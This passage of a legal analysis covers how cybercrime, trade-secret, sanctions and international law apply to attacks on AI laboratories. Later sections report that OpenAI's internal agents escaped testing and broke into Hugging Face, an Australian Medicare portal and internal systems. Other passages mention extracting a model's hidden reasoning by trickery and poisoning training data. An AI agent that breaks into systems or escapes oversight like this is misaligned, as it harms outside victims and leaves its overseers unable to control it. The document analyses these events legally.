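| China | Up to 3 years, or 7 in especially serious cases | Up to 10 years; a separate offence covers theft for foreigners | The act or its result was in China; Chinese citizens abroad; some serious crimes by foreigners abroad |

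The three systems agree closely on hacking but much less on stealing information. English criminal courts do not treat information as property that can be stolen, a principle they applied in the 1970s to a student who obtained an exam paper in advance. An engineer in London who takes a training method to another British company may face a civil suit, and perhaps a charge of computer misuse, but not a charge of stealing the method. If he takes it on behalf of a foreign power, he faces up to 14 years in prison under the National Security Act 2023.

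China's separate offence, added in 2021, covers stealing, buying or illegally providing trade secrets for any foreign organisation or person. This is wider than the American offence of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's convictions for that offence because the evidence did not show that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. If an engineer took a Hangzhou laboratory's files for an American start-up, a Chinese prosecutor would not need to prove any link to the American government.

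Chinese law also gives some computers extra protection. Merely entering a system used in state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology is a crime. For other systems, the intruder must also obtain data or take control, and the circumstances must be serious. It's unclear whether a private AI laboratory's computers count as advanced science, but either way the law covers an attacker who copies the weights.

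### An American who attacks a Chinese laboratory

Suppose a programmer in Seattle hacks a laboratory in Hangzhou and takes its weights from servers in Singapore. He has broken Chinese and Singaporean law. He has probably also broken the CFAA if the laboratory has American customers, and he may have committed trade secret theft, because the Economic Espionage Act applies to American citizens wherever they act. American prosecutors can choose whether to bring such a case, and they may be reluctant to bring one that would mainly benefit a Chinese competitor.

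China can issue a warrant for his arrest, but the United States is unlikely to extradite him because the two countries have no extradition treaty. If he travels to one of the dozens of countries that do have such a treaty with China, he risks arrest and extradition, as the Shanghai programmer does on holiday.

The two examples differ most in the civil claim. The Hangzhou laboratory can sue the programmer in an American court under the same statutes as an American company, and the court can order his house and savings seized to pay damages. A Chinese victim may therefore have a better chance of collecting damages from an American thief than an American victim has of collecting from a Chinese one. To sue, however, the laboratory would have to describe its secrets to a foreign court and let the other side's lawyers request documents, and Chinese law restricts what data it may hand over.

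If the American was working for the NSA, most of these routes are unavailable. The CFAA and the Economic Espionage Act exempt lawfully authorised operations, and the American government can refuse to confirm that an operation took place. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. They have not stood trial, and neither have most of the Chinese officers whom American prosecutors have charged.

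### Why state hackers seldom face trial

In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged state hackers with this kind of crime. None of the five has stood trial. The Chinese government employed them, so it had no reason to hand them over, and a government whose hackers work from their own country can tell them not to travel abroad.

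Trials are rare because they depend on the suspect travelling to a country that will arrest him. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, who had come to meet a GE Aviation engineer he hoped to recruit. Belgium extradited him, and an American jury convicted him of economic espionage. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison but returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei when he arrived in Milan. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking Covid-19 researchers for the same ministry.

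Prosecutors still bring cases that they do not expect to try. An indictment makes it dangerous for the accused to travel, supports sanctions and gives the government a formal way to publish its evidence, although no defence lawyer tests that evidence if the accused never appears. Indictments may also make this kind of hacking less attractive to talented graduates who want to travel abroad.

### Suing a government

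A laboratory that cannot bring a hacker to court usually cannot sue the state behind him either, because of state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not normally judge another country. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 grants foreign states immunity unless one of its exceptions applies.

Courts have applied the exception for injuries caused by wrongful acts only when the whole wrong took place in the United States, so it is not enough that the stolen files belonged to an American company. A federal appeals court dismissed an American's suit against Ethiopia in 2017 for this reason. He said that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware, but the people who planned the attack and sent the program were abroad. In 2019 another court dismissed the Democratic Party's suit against Russia over the hacking of its emails. The requirement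 therefore helps protect states that hack from their own territory.

A second exception covers commercial activity. A state-owned company that stole a training method and sold a model based on it could lose its immunity, because selling software is something private companies do. An intelligence service that steals the method for its own use is much more likely to keep its immunity, since American courts have tended to treat spying as a government activity even when the victim suffers a commercial loss.

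English courts have been more willing to hear such cases. In 2022 the High Court allowed a Saudi dissident in London to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. The court relied on an exception to state immunity for personal injury, which in his case was psychiatric. The exception also covers damage to physical property, but it would not help a laboratory whose files had been copied, because copying causes neither kind of harm.

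Private contractors are easier to sue than the governments that hire them. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for, but an American appeals court rejected that argument in 2021. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, later won its case against NSO. By the same reasoning, a Chengdu hacking firm could not claim the Chinese state's immunity in an American court just because it worked for the state, although any damages could be hard to collect.

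### What sanctions add

Sanctions do not require an arrest or a trial. A 2015 executive order lets the American government freeze the American assets of foreigners it holds responsible for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, and bar Americans from doing business with them. A law passed at the end of 2022 requires sanctions for significant theft of American trade secrets. The European Union and the United Kingdom can also impose sanctions for cyber attacks.

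The effect of sanctions depends on what the target needs from abroad. A hacker on a government salary, with no foreign bank account, may hardly notice them. A company that wants dollars, advanced chips or Western customers can lose a great deal, particularly because foreign banks often avoid sanctioned firms voluntarily. Sanctions are therefore more useful against the company that profits from a theft than against the person who carried it out. The five Chinese entities that the State Department sanctioned over their ties to Ding are targets of this kind.

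A hacked company that pays a ransom to a sanctioned group can also face a civil penalty in the United States, even if it didn't know whom it was paying. A 2021 Chinese law lets Beijing punish, in retaliation, those who help to impose foreign sanctions on Chinese companies, and lets the companies sue anyone who carries out the sanctions.

Governments need much less proof to impose sanctions than to win a conviction. They can therefore respond to an operation that they could never take to trial, but being on a sanctions list is weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction.

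### Security research without an invitation

The owner's permission makes a security test lawful, so the rules of a bug bounty matter. Hacktron's researchers proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's code under a programme that invited such tests. Without that invitation, the same act would have been unauthorised access, whatever their motive.

A laboratory can authorise tests of its own systems, but not entry to a supplier's servers. Hacktron and Cathedral both started with flaws in outside software, and if a supplier runs that software on its own computers, a researcher may need the supplier's permission as well. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking a rule about disclosure. Such a breach does not obviously make the earlier access a crime, but it could matter if the programme gave permission only to people who followed all its rules.

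Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. Such research is testing done solely to find or repair a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. A researcher who demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The policy is not a legal defence, does not stop the laboratory from suing, and does not bind a state prosecutor in Texas or a federal prosecutor in Germany.

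Someone who tests a foreign laboratory therefore has to comply with the strictest law among the countries involved. The British Computer Misuse Act was passed in 1990 without a research defence, and security companies have campaigned for one for years. Portugal adopted a limited exemption for security research in December 2025. A foreigner who tests a Chinese laboratory has particular reason to be careful, because China's rule that flaws must be reported to the state before they are made public also affects what he can safely publish.

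### Distillation and the law

A company that distils a laboratory's model through customer accounts usually has permission to use the model, at least at first. Whether the company commits a crime depends on how it gets and keeps the accounts.

Training on a model's answers when the terms of service forbid it is a breach of contract, and the laboratory can sue. It is much less certain whether this is also hacking. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court left open whether limits on access count if they are only in a contract and not in the software. In a 2016 case brought by Facebook, the federal appeals court for California held that breaking a website's terms is not enough to violate the CFAA. It also held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after being told to stop and got round a block on its internet addresses.

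On that reasoning, Anthropic's best hacking claim is against companies that came back under false names after it closed their accounts, because the closures are evidence that they knew they were unwelcome. A case over stolen credit cards or access keys is simpler, because using them is fraud.

Trade secret law is hard to apply to Claude's ordinary answers, which are not secret because Anthropic sells them to anyone it accepts as a customer. American and European law also allow reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Claude's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify as a trade secret because Anthropic takes steps to conceal it. American law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a company that lied to get an account and then tricked the model into revealing its reasoning would struggle to defend that as reverse engineering.

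Copyright probably gives the laboratory even less protection. American courts require a human author, so the laboratory would struggle to claim ownership of text its model wrote.

None of this makes Chinese defendants easier to reach. In practice, the legal claims may be most useful against proxy services and payment companies with offices in countries that cooperate with the United States.

### Hitting back

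If a laboratory traced its stolen weights to a server in Singapore, American law would not allow it to break in and delete them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no exception for victims, so the laboratory would need permission from someone with authority over the server, such as its owner. The owner may be an innocent company whose machine the thieves have hijacked.

Two bills, in 2017 and 2019, would have given American victims a limited defence if they entered an attacker's computer to identify him or recover their files. Congress passed neither. Even if it had, the laboratory's staff could have faced prosecution in Singapore. Supporters of such bills point out that the police are often too slow, and an attacker can copy the weights to ten other places while a court considers an application. But the speed of copying weakens the case for hacking back, because the laboratory would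 rarely know that it had deleted the last copy.

A laboratory may defend its own network and ask the hosting company to disconnect the server. It can also ask a court for help. Microsoft has repeatedly obtained American court orders to take control of internet addresses that hackers used.

Defensive AI agents could make accidental hacking back more likely. An agent told to trace stolen files might break into somebody else's computer to find them, even though no person had decided that it should.

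### When a laboratory's own agent breaks in

Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind as well as an act. A court cannot convict an AI agent, so a prosecutor has to find a person or company with that state of mind. This is simple if an engineer orders an agent to break into a competitor's systems, because she is as guilty as if she had written a program to do it.

Nothing published suggests that any OpenAI employee told the agents to enter Hugging Face. The CFAA requires intentional access. It also punishes people who recklessly cause damage, meaning that they consciously take an unreasonable risk of it, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally. American companies are criminally liable for what their employees do at work, so if no employee intended the access, it is hard to show that the company did. The main British offence likewise requires a person to intend to gain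 access and to know that they have no permission.

A prosecutor might try to get round this by pointing to repetition, but that is a weak basis for a conviction. Courts sometimes treat people as intending a result that they knew was virtually certain. If each test run had, to use an invented figure, a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in somewhere, at least one break-in would be almost certain after 10,000 runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is over 99.99 per cent). The same argument would apply to any laboratory that runs enough risky tests. However, a construction company may be nearly sure that someone will be injured over 20 years of building, and people would not normally say that it intends each accident.

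Negligence is more promising, although it normally leads to damages rather than prison. The victim has to show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the harm. A laboratory that removes a model's safeguards and gives it hacking problems in a badly sealed environment would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. But American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes financial loss without injury or damage to property. A company whose engineers spent a week cleaning up after an agent might therefore have no claim, or one too small to justify the legal fees.

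A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a laboratory from arguing in its defence that its AI agent caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

### The inquiries over Hugging Face

American states have been the most active. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. Its leader, the Iowa Attorney General, asked the company to preserve its records and to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August, alleging a "complete lack of oversight". Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports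 that OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI.

Clough (2026) reports in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* that members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator behind the inquiry, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Senators can demand documents from a company and embarrass it, but they cannot find it liable.

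California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco under two broad state laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. California can therefore make its case without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

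The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on its tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered attacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it had appropriate safeguards. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot".

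The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI itself reported these losses of control, and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. Bonta made them sound similar to the Hugging Face incident when he called it "only one of 80 known incidents". Some may have ended inside OpenAI's own network. The complaint describes one attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical internal systems.

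A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, and it is usually physical, such as a polluted river. California argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone with a computer on the internet, and that this danger outweighs the tests' value to society. The danger may well be real, but a court might hesitate to apply public nuisance law to people whom no agent has yet affected.

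California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), published in Broadband Breakfast. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer each statement reached. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company more than either sum.

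California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company cooperated. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. His complaint about whom California chose to sue is fair, but it is a poor defence because, if every laboratory knew of the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too.

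No court has ruled on any of these claims.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website about a month before other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in America). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system.

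OpenAI later told the agency responsible that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The agent obtained aggregate health figures and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's visits to three other government sites, including the institute's, as "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt to get non-public data.

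Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the break-in on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and that Albanese said the government would consider referring it to the police. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that by November the Australian Federal Police had not begun an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but no court has decided whether anyone committed a crime.

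Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data and unauthorised changes to it, so even the test file could matter. The offence requires someone who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised, which is again a difficulty when an agent acts alone. However, Australian law makes it easier than American law to attribute intention to a company, because a court can consider whether the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Bonta's allegation about OpenAI's internal culture, if proved, would therefore be more directly relevant to a criminal case in Australia than to one in the United States.

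On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It has not released the full report, but it plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is liable for bribes its associates pay for its benefit unless it proves it had adequate procedures to stop them. If the AI offence followed that model, prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the break-in, and the laboratory would have to prove that its precautions had been adequate.

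AI companies will also have to report incidents, Albanese said. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome such a law, and that they can currently choose whether to tell the victim. The review is more cautious, recommending only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an independent blog post. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027, and HeadTopics expects companies that report promptly to get some protection from penalties. Without such protection, a laboratory that discovers a break-in by its own agent has a reason to keep quiet, because its report could be used as evidence against it.

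A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the break-in. It had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, so at least 29 of those days passed after it knew. For most of the other 54 days, it apparently had not noticed what its agent had done, so a duty to report would not have helped.

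## International law on state attacks

A state that hacks a foreign laboratory can usually avoid a lawsuit, because national courts rarely judge other governments. It still has obligations to other states under international law, but the laboratory has no claim of its own under those rules. If a foreign intelligence service steals OpenAI's weights, only the American government can bring a claim, and it may prefer not to. It may also have no court to go to, since the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The rules matter mainly because they determine what the victim's government may lawfully do in response.

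No treaty sets out when one state may hack another. Most of the law is customary, meaning it arises when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Lawyers read governments' published positions to find out what states believe. They also use the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which sets out how a group of experts thought existing law applied to cyber operations. The manual is not legally binding, although the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, hosted the experts' work.

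### Spying in peacetime

No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the Tallinn experts concluded that spying by computer does not in itself violate international law, but that the method used might. A spy agency that disables a power station to get into a laboratory is therefore responsible for the damage, whatever information it wanted. A minority thought that espionage excused some otherwise unlawful acts.

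Most lawyers think international law contains no separate ban on spying for commercial gain. The World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement requires members to protect trade secrets, but members have not agreed that this duty covers espionage by a foreign state. So under general international law, it makes little difference whether a state copies an AI model for its army or for a favoured company.

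### The dispute over sovereignty

Sovereignty includes a state's authority over its own territory. Governments agree that a foreign agent may not search an office in San Francisco without American permission. They disagree about whether breaking into the office's computers from abroad also violates US sovereignty.

In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) sorts governments into three camps. France and the 55-member African Union hold that a state breaches another country's sovereignty whenever it accesses computers there without authorisation. In 2024 Austria took a similar position and applied it to industrial espionage.

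Most Western governments, like the Tallinn experts, find a breach of sovereignty only if a cyber operation causes physical damage, stops something from working or interferes with a government function, such as an election. Thresholds vary by country. According to CCDCOE, Canada sees no breach in remote access with negligible effects, and counts a loss of functionality only if it causes harm comparable to physical damage. In its position published in the Cyber Policy Portal, Germany says an attack on a company can breach sovereignty even if the company is not critical infrastructure.

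Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The American position is vaguer. In 2020 the Pentagon's chief lawyer said that state practice did not support a general ban on hacking into another country, and pointed out that many governments had said nothing about well-known intrusions. The following year the United States said that such operations could break international law "in certain circumstances", without specifying them.

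Kurosaki explains these positions by self-interest. Countries with powerful hacking agencies want to keep using them, while countries that are mostly targets want protection. He thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position. China and Russia both defend sovereignty and are often accused of hacking, but he argues that their conduct does not weaken the rule, because a state that denies an intrusion is not claiming a right to intrude. However, Britain openly rejects the rule and the United States avoids endorsing it. Their views carry particular weight because they do so much of the hacking, and while they hold those views, it is hard to say that custom has settled the question.

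### Intervention, force and the duty to prevent harm

The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another state in matters the other is free to decide, such as its economic policy. Secret theft almost never counts as coercion, because it cannot put pressure on a government that does not know about it.

The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. To decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force, lawyers generally ask whether its scale and effects resemble those of a conventional attack. The usual example is Stuxnet, a program that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, note in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that many people call it a use of force but no state has done so. Self-defence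 requires an armed attack, the gravest kind of force. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether severe disruption of critical infrastructure could qualify as an armed attack if it destroyed nothing.

Due diligence is the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1949 to mines in Albanian waters. Governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace, and the UN's version is one of the 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour it adopted in 2015. Even if the duty is binding, it may not require China to stop private hackers from stealing weights. The Tallinn experts limited it to operations that violate another state's rights and have serious consequences for that state, and on the effects view of sovereignty, copying a file meets neither condition.

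Under other UN norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure and should protect the security of supply chains. These norms could cover an attack on a large data centre or on software that laboratories download, but none mentions commercial espionage.

### Three attacks on a laboratory

Suppose that a foreign intelligence service attacks an American laboratory.

| Rule | Copying the weights | Corrupting a training run | Disabling a data centre |
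|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty, if unauthorised access is enough | Breach | Breach if the attacker enters the laboratory's systems | Breach |
| Sovereignty, if it takes harmful effects | Probably no breach | Unclear until the damage shows | Breach if the damage or loss of function is serious |
| Non-intervention | No breach | Breach only if the aim is to coerce the government | Breach only if the aim is to coerce the government |
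| Ban on force | No breach | Almost certainly no breach | Breach if the damage resembles that of a bomb |

Copying weights leaves the original working, so the effects view gives the victim almost no grounds for complaint. Kurosaki argues that stealing weights is worse than ordinary espionage because the victim loses a capability and not just information about one. He compares it with the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, discovered in 2015, which a former head of the CIA and NSA called "honorable espionage work". The comparison shows that weights could be much more useful to a thief than personnel records, but the laboratory still has its model. No established rule protects the lead that the laboratory's country loses over the thief's country.

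The damage from corrupting a training run may stay hidden for months. A defender of the effects view could say that a model with a hidden trigger is faulty from the start. The laboratory cannot prove this until somebody finds the fault, so its government has no clear case when a response would be most useful. Kurosaki considers this a reason to make unauthorised access itself the breach. However, this solution does not fit one of his own examples, research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of major training datasets for $60. The researchers' cheapest method was to buy expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to, which does not involve breaking into anyone's computer.

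An attack that disables a data centre's cooling and ruins thousands of chips causes physical damage, so it breaches sovereignty on the effects view and may be a use of force. Flooding the same data centre's servers with traffic for an afternoon probably neither breaches sovereignty nor amounts to a use of force. If an American laboratory rents its servers in Dublin, a destructive attack on them violates Irish sovereignty, and the United States may have no sovereignty claim.

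Iran's physical strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026 undeniably began an armed conflict with both countries, according to Just Security. In war, an attacker may target a data centre only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. This is hard to judge because the same data centre may run an army's AI model and a bank's payments. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) notes that some banks in the Emirates reported outages after the strikes. The law has not settled how far a loss of online services counts as civilian harm.

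### When a hacker's act is the state's act

A state is responsible only for conduct that counts as its own under international law. The tests for this are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but governments including Australia apply much of the articles' content to cyberspace as customary law, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*.

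The acts of intelligence officers and soldiers count as the state's, even if they exceed their orders. A private group's acts count if the group follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts those acts as its own. The International Court of Justice interprets control narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it lacked proof that the United States had controlled the operations in which they occurred.

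If a Chinese agency paid the contractor i-Soon to break into a named inbox, the break-in was China's act. If i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer, the break-in was probably not China's act, and buying the results may not be enough for China to adopt it. China would also not be responsible for its companies' distillation campaigns just because it knew about them, since knowing about a campaign does not amount to instructing or controlling it.

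Under the same tests, the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by OpenAI's agent was not an act of the United States unless the government directed it, because OpenAI is a private company.

### What the victim state may do

Any government may respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. Countermeasures are acts that would normally break an obligation to another state but are lawful because that state broke the law first. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state stop and repair the harm, not to punish it. The victim state normally has to demand that the other state do so before it takes countermeasures, though it can act at once if it urgently needs to protect its rights. If it blames the wrong country, its countermeasure is unlawful.

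The rules on countermeasures are hard to apply to stolen weights. The United States could demand that the thief delete every copy, but it could not verify the deletion, so it would not know when to end its countermeasures. A laboratory cannot take countermeasures itself. Governments disagree about whether allies may take them on a victim state's behalf. Estonia has said that they may, and France has said that they may not.

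Kurosaki's paradox is that the United States and Britain want legal protection for their AI but have taken legal positions under which they lack it. If unauthorised access does not breach international law, they have no right to take countermeasures when a state steals model weights. They could plead necessity, but that requires a grave and imminent danger, which is hard to prove when the harm is hidden. They can still impose sanctions and bring indictments, though these do not establish that the theft broke international law.

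This inconsistency is real, but it may harm the two countries less than Kurosaki suggests. A government that considers access without serious effects lawful can enter the thief's network to find out what was taken without having to justify the entry as a countermeasure. Under the French view, that government would have a stronger complaint, but much of its own spying would also be unlawful.

### The promise of 2015 and the talks of 2026

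In September 2015 the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that steals trade secrets to benefit their companies. That November the G20 countries adopted similar words, condemning such theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both were political commitments rather than treaties.

China's promise may have reduced break-ins for a while. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply since mid-2014. The decline began more than a year before the promise and soon after the United States indicted five Chinese officers, and FireEye also pointed to China's reorganisation of its armed forces. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the promise. That December American prosecutors charged two hackers who had allegedly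 worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies, and Britain joined the United States in condemning the campaign. China denied the accusations.

The promise would have protected AI laboratories poorly even if both countries had kept it. It does not mention sabotage or cover theft for military or intelligence purposes, and a state can use the same model for its army and its companies.

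The new talks do not close these gaps. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government mentioned theft in describing the dialogue. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Bessent also said that the allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia's former chief executive had not come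 up in the leaders' meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The incident channel may still help with accidental break-ins. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent entering websites in either country without permission. A quick call could stop China from mistaking an American company's runaway agent for an NSA operation. China would have to believe the caller, though, and a government caught spying could also blame an agent.

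### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

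Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not rely on promises not to use those weapons, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project. They could probably do so, because the project would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide or put underground, and chips from a fragile supply chain. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to race to build superintelligence.

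The threats would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. The main trigger would be a project in which AI systems did all the research needed to build their successors. Governments would discuss these limits in advance and, ideally, agree on inspections.

Bombing a data centre, or threatening to, is very hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which bans both the use and the threat of force. A threat to bomb is lawful only if the bombing itself would be. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that seeking total dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", so sabotage would be self-defence. Few international lawyers would accept this for research alone. Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could count as an imminent armed attack.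 When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. Countermeasures are not available either, because they require an earlier breach of international law, and building a powerful model is not normally a breach.

The lower steps are easier to justify. Corn and Jensen conclude that the United States could design operations that corrupt Chinese training data without amounting to a use of force or an intervention. But an operation is coercive if it aims to dictate another state's decisions, as deterrence does. The same sabotage may therefore be harder to justify as an announced warning than as a secret attempt to slow a rival.

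A treaty could solve part of the problem, since states can consent to inspections and penalties. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, cites an earlier proposal that members of an AI agreement be willing to bomb a data centre in a country outside it. Such an agreement could not bind that country or make the attack lawful.

Illegality might not stop a state that feared for its survival, so critics also ask whether the threats would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or suffers an attack. If sabotage succeeded nine times out of ten and the victim lost only its programme, racing would still offer a one in ten chance of success, while giving in would offer none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can push a rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend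 money on protection, even if it continues. That is useful, but it falls short of preventing superintelligence. To make racing clearly worse than stopping, the threats would have to cover more than the programme, which would make them harder to justify in law.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence because states could not identify an attacker or retaliate as reliably as they could after a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, so it works even if the victim never learns who did it. But they also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which won't happen if the rival blames a software fault.

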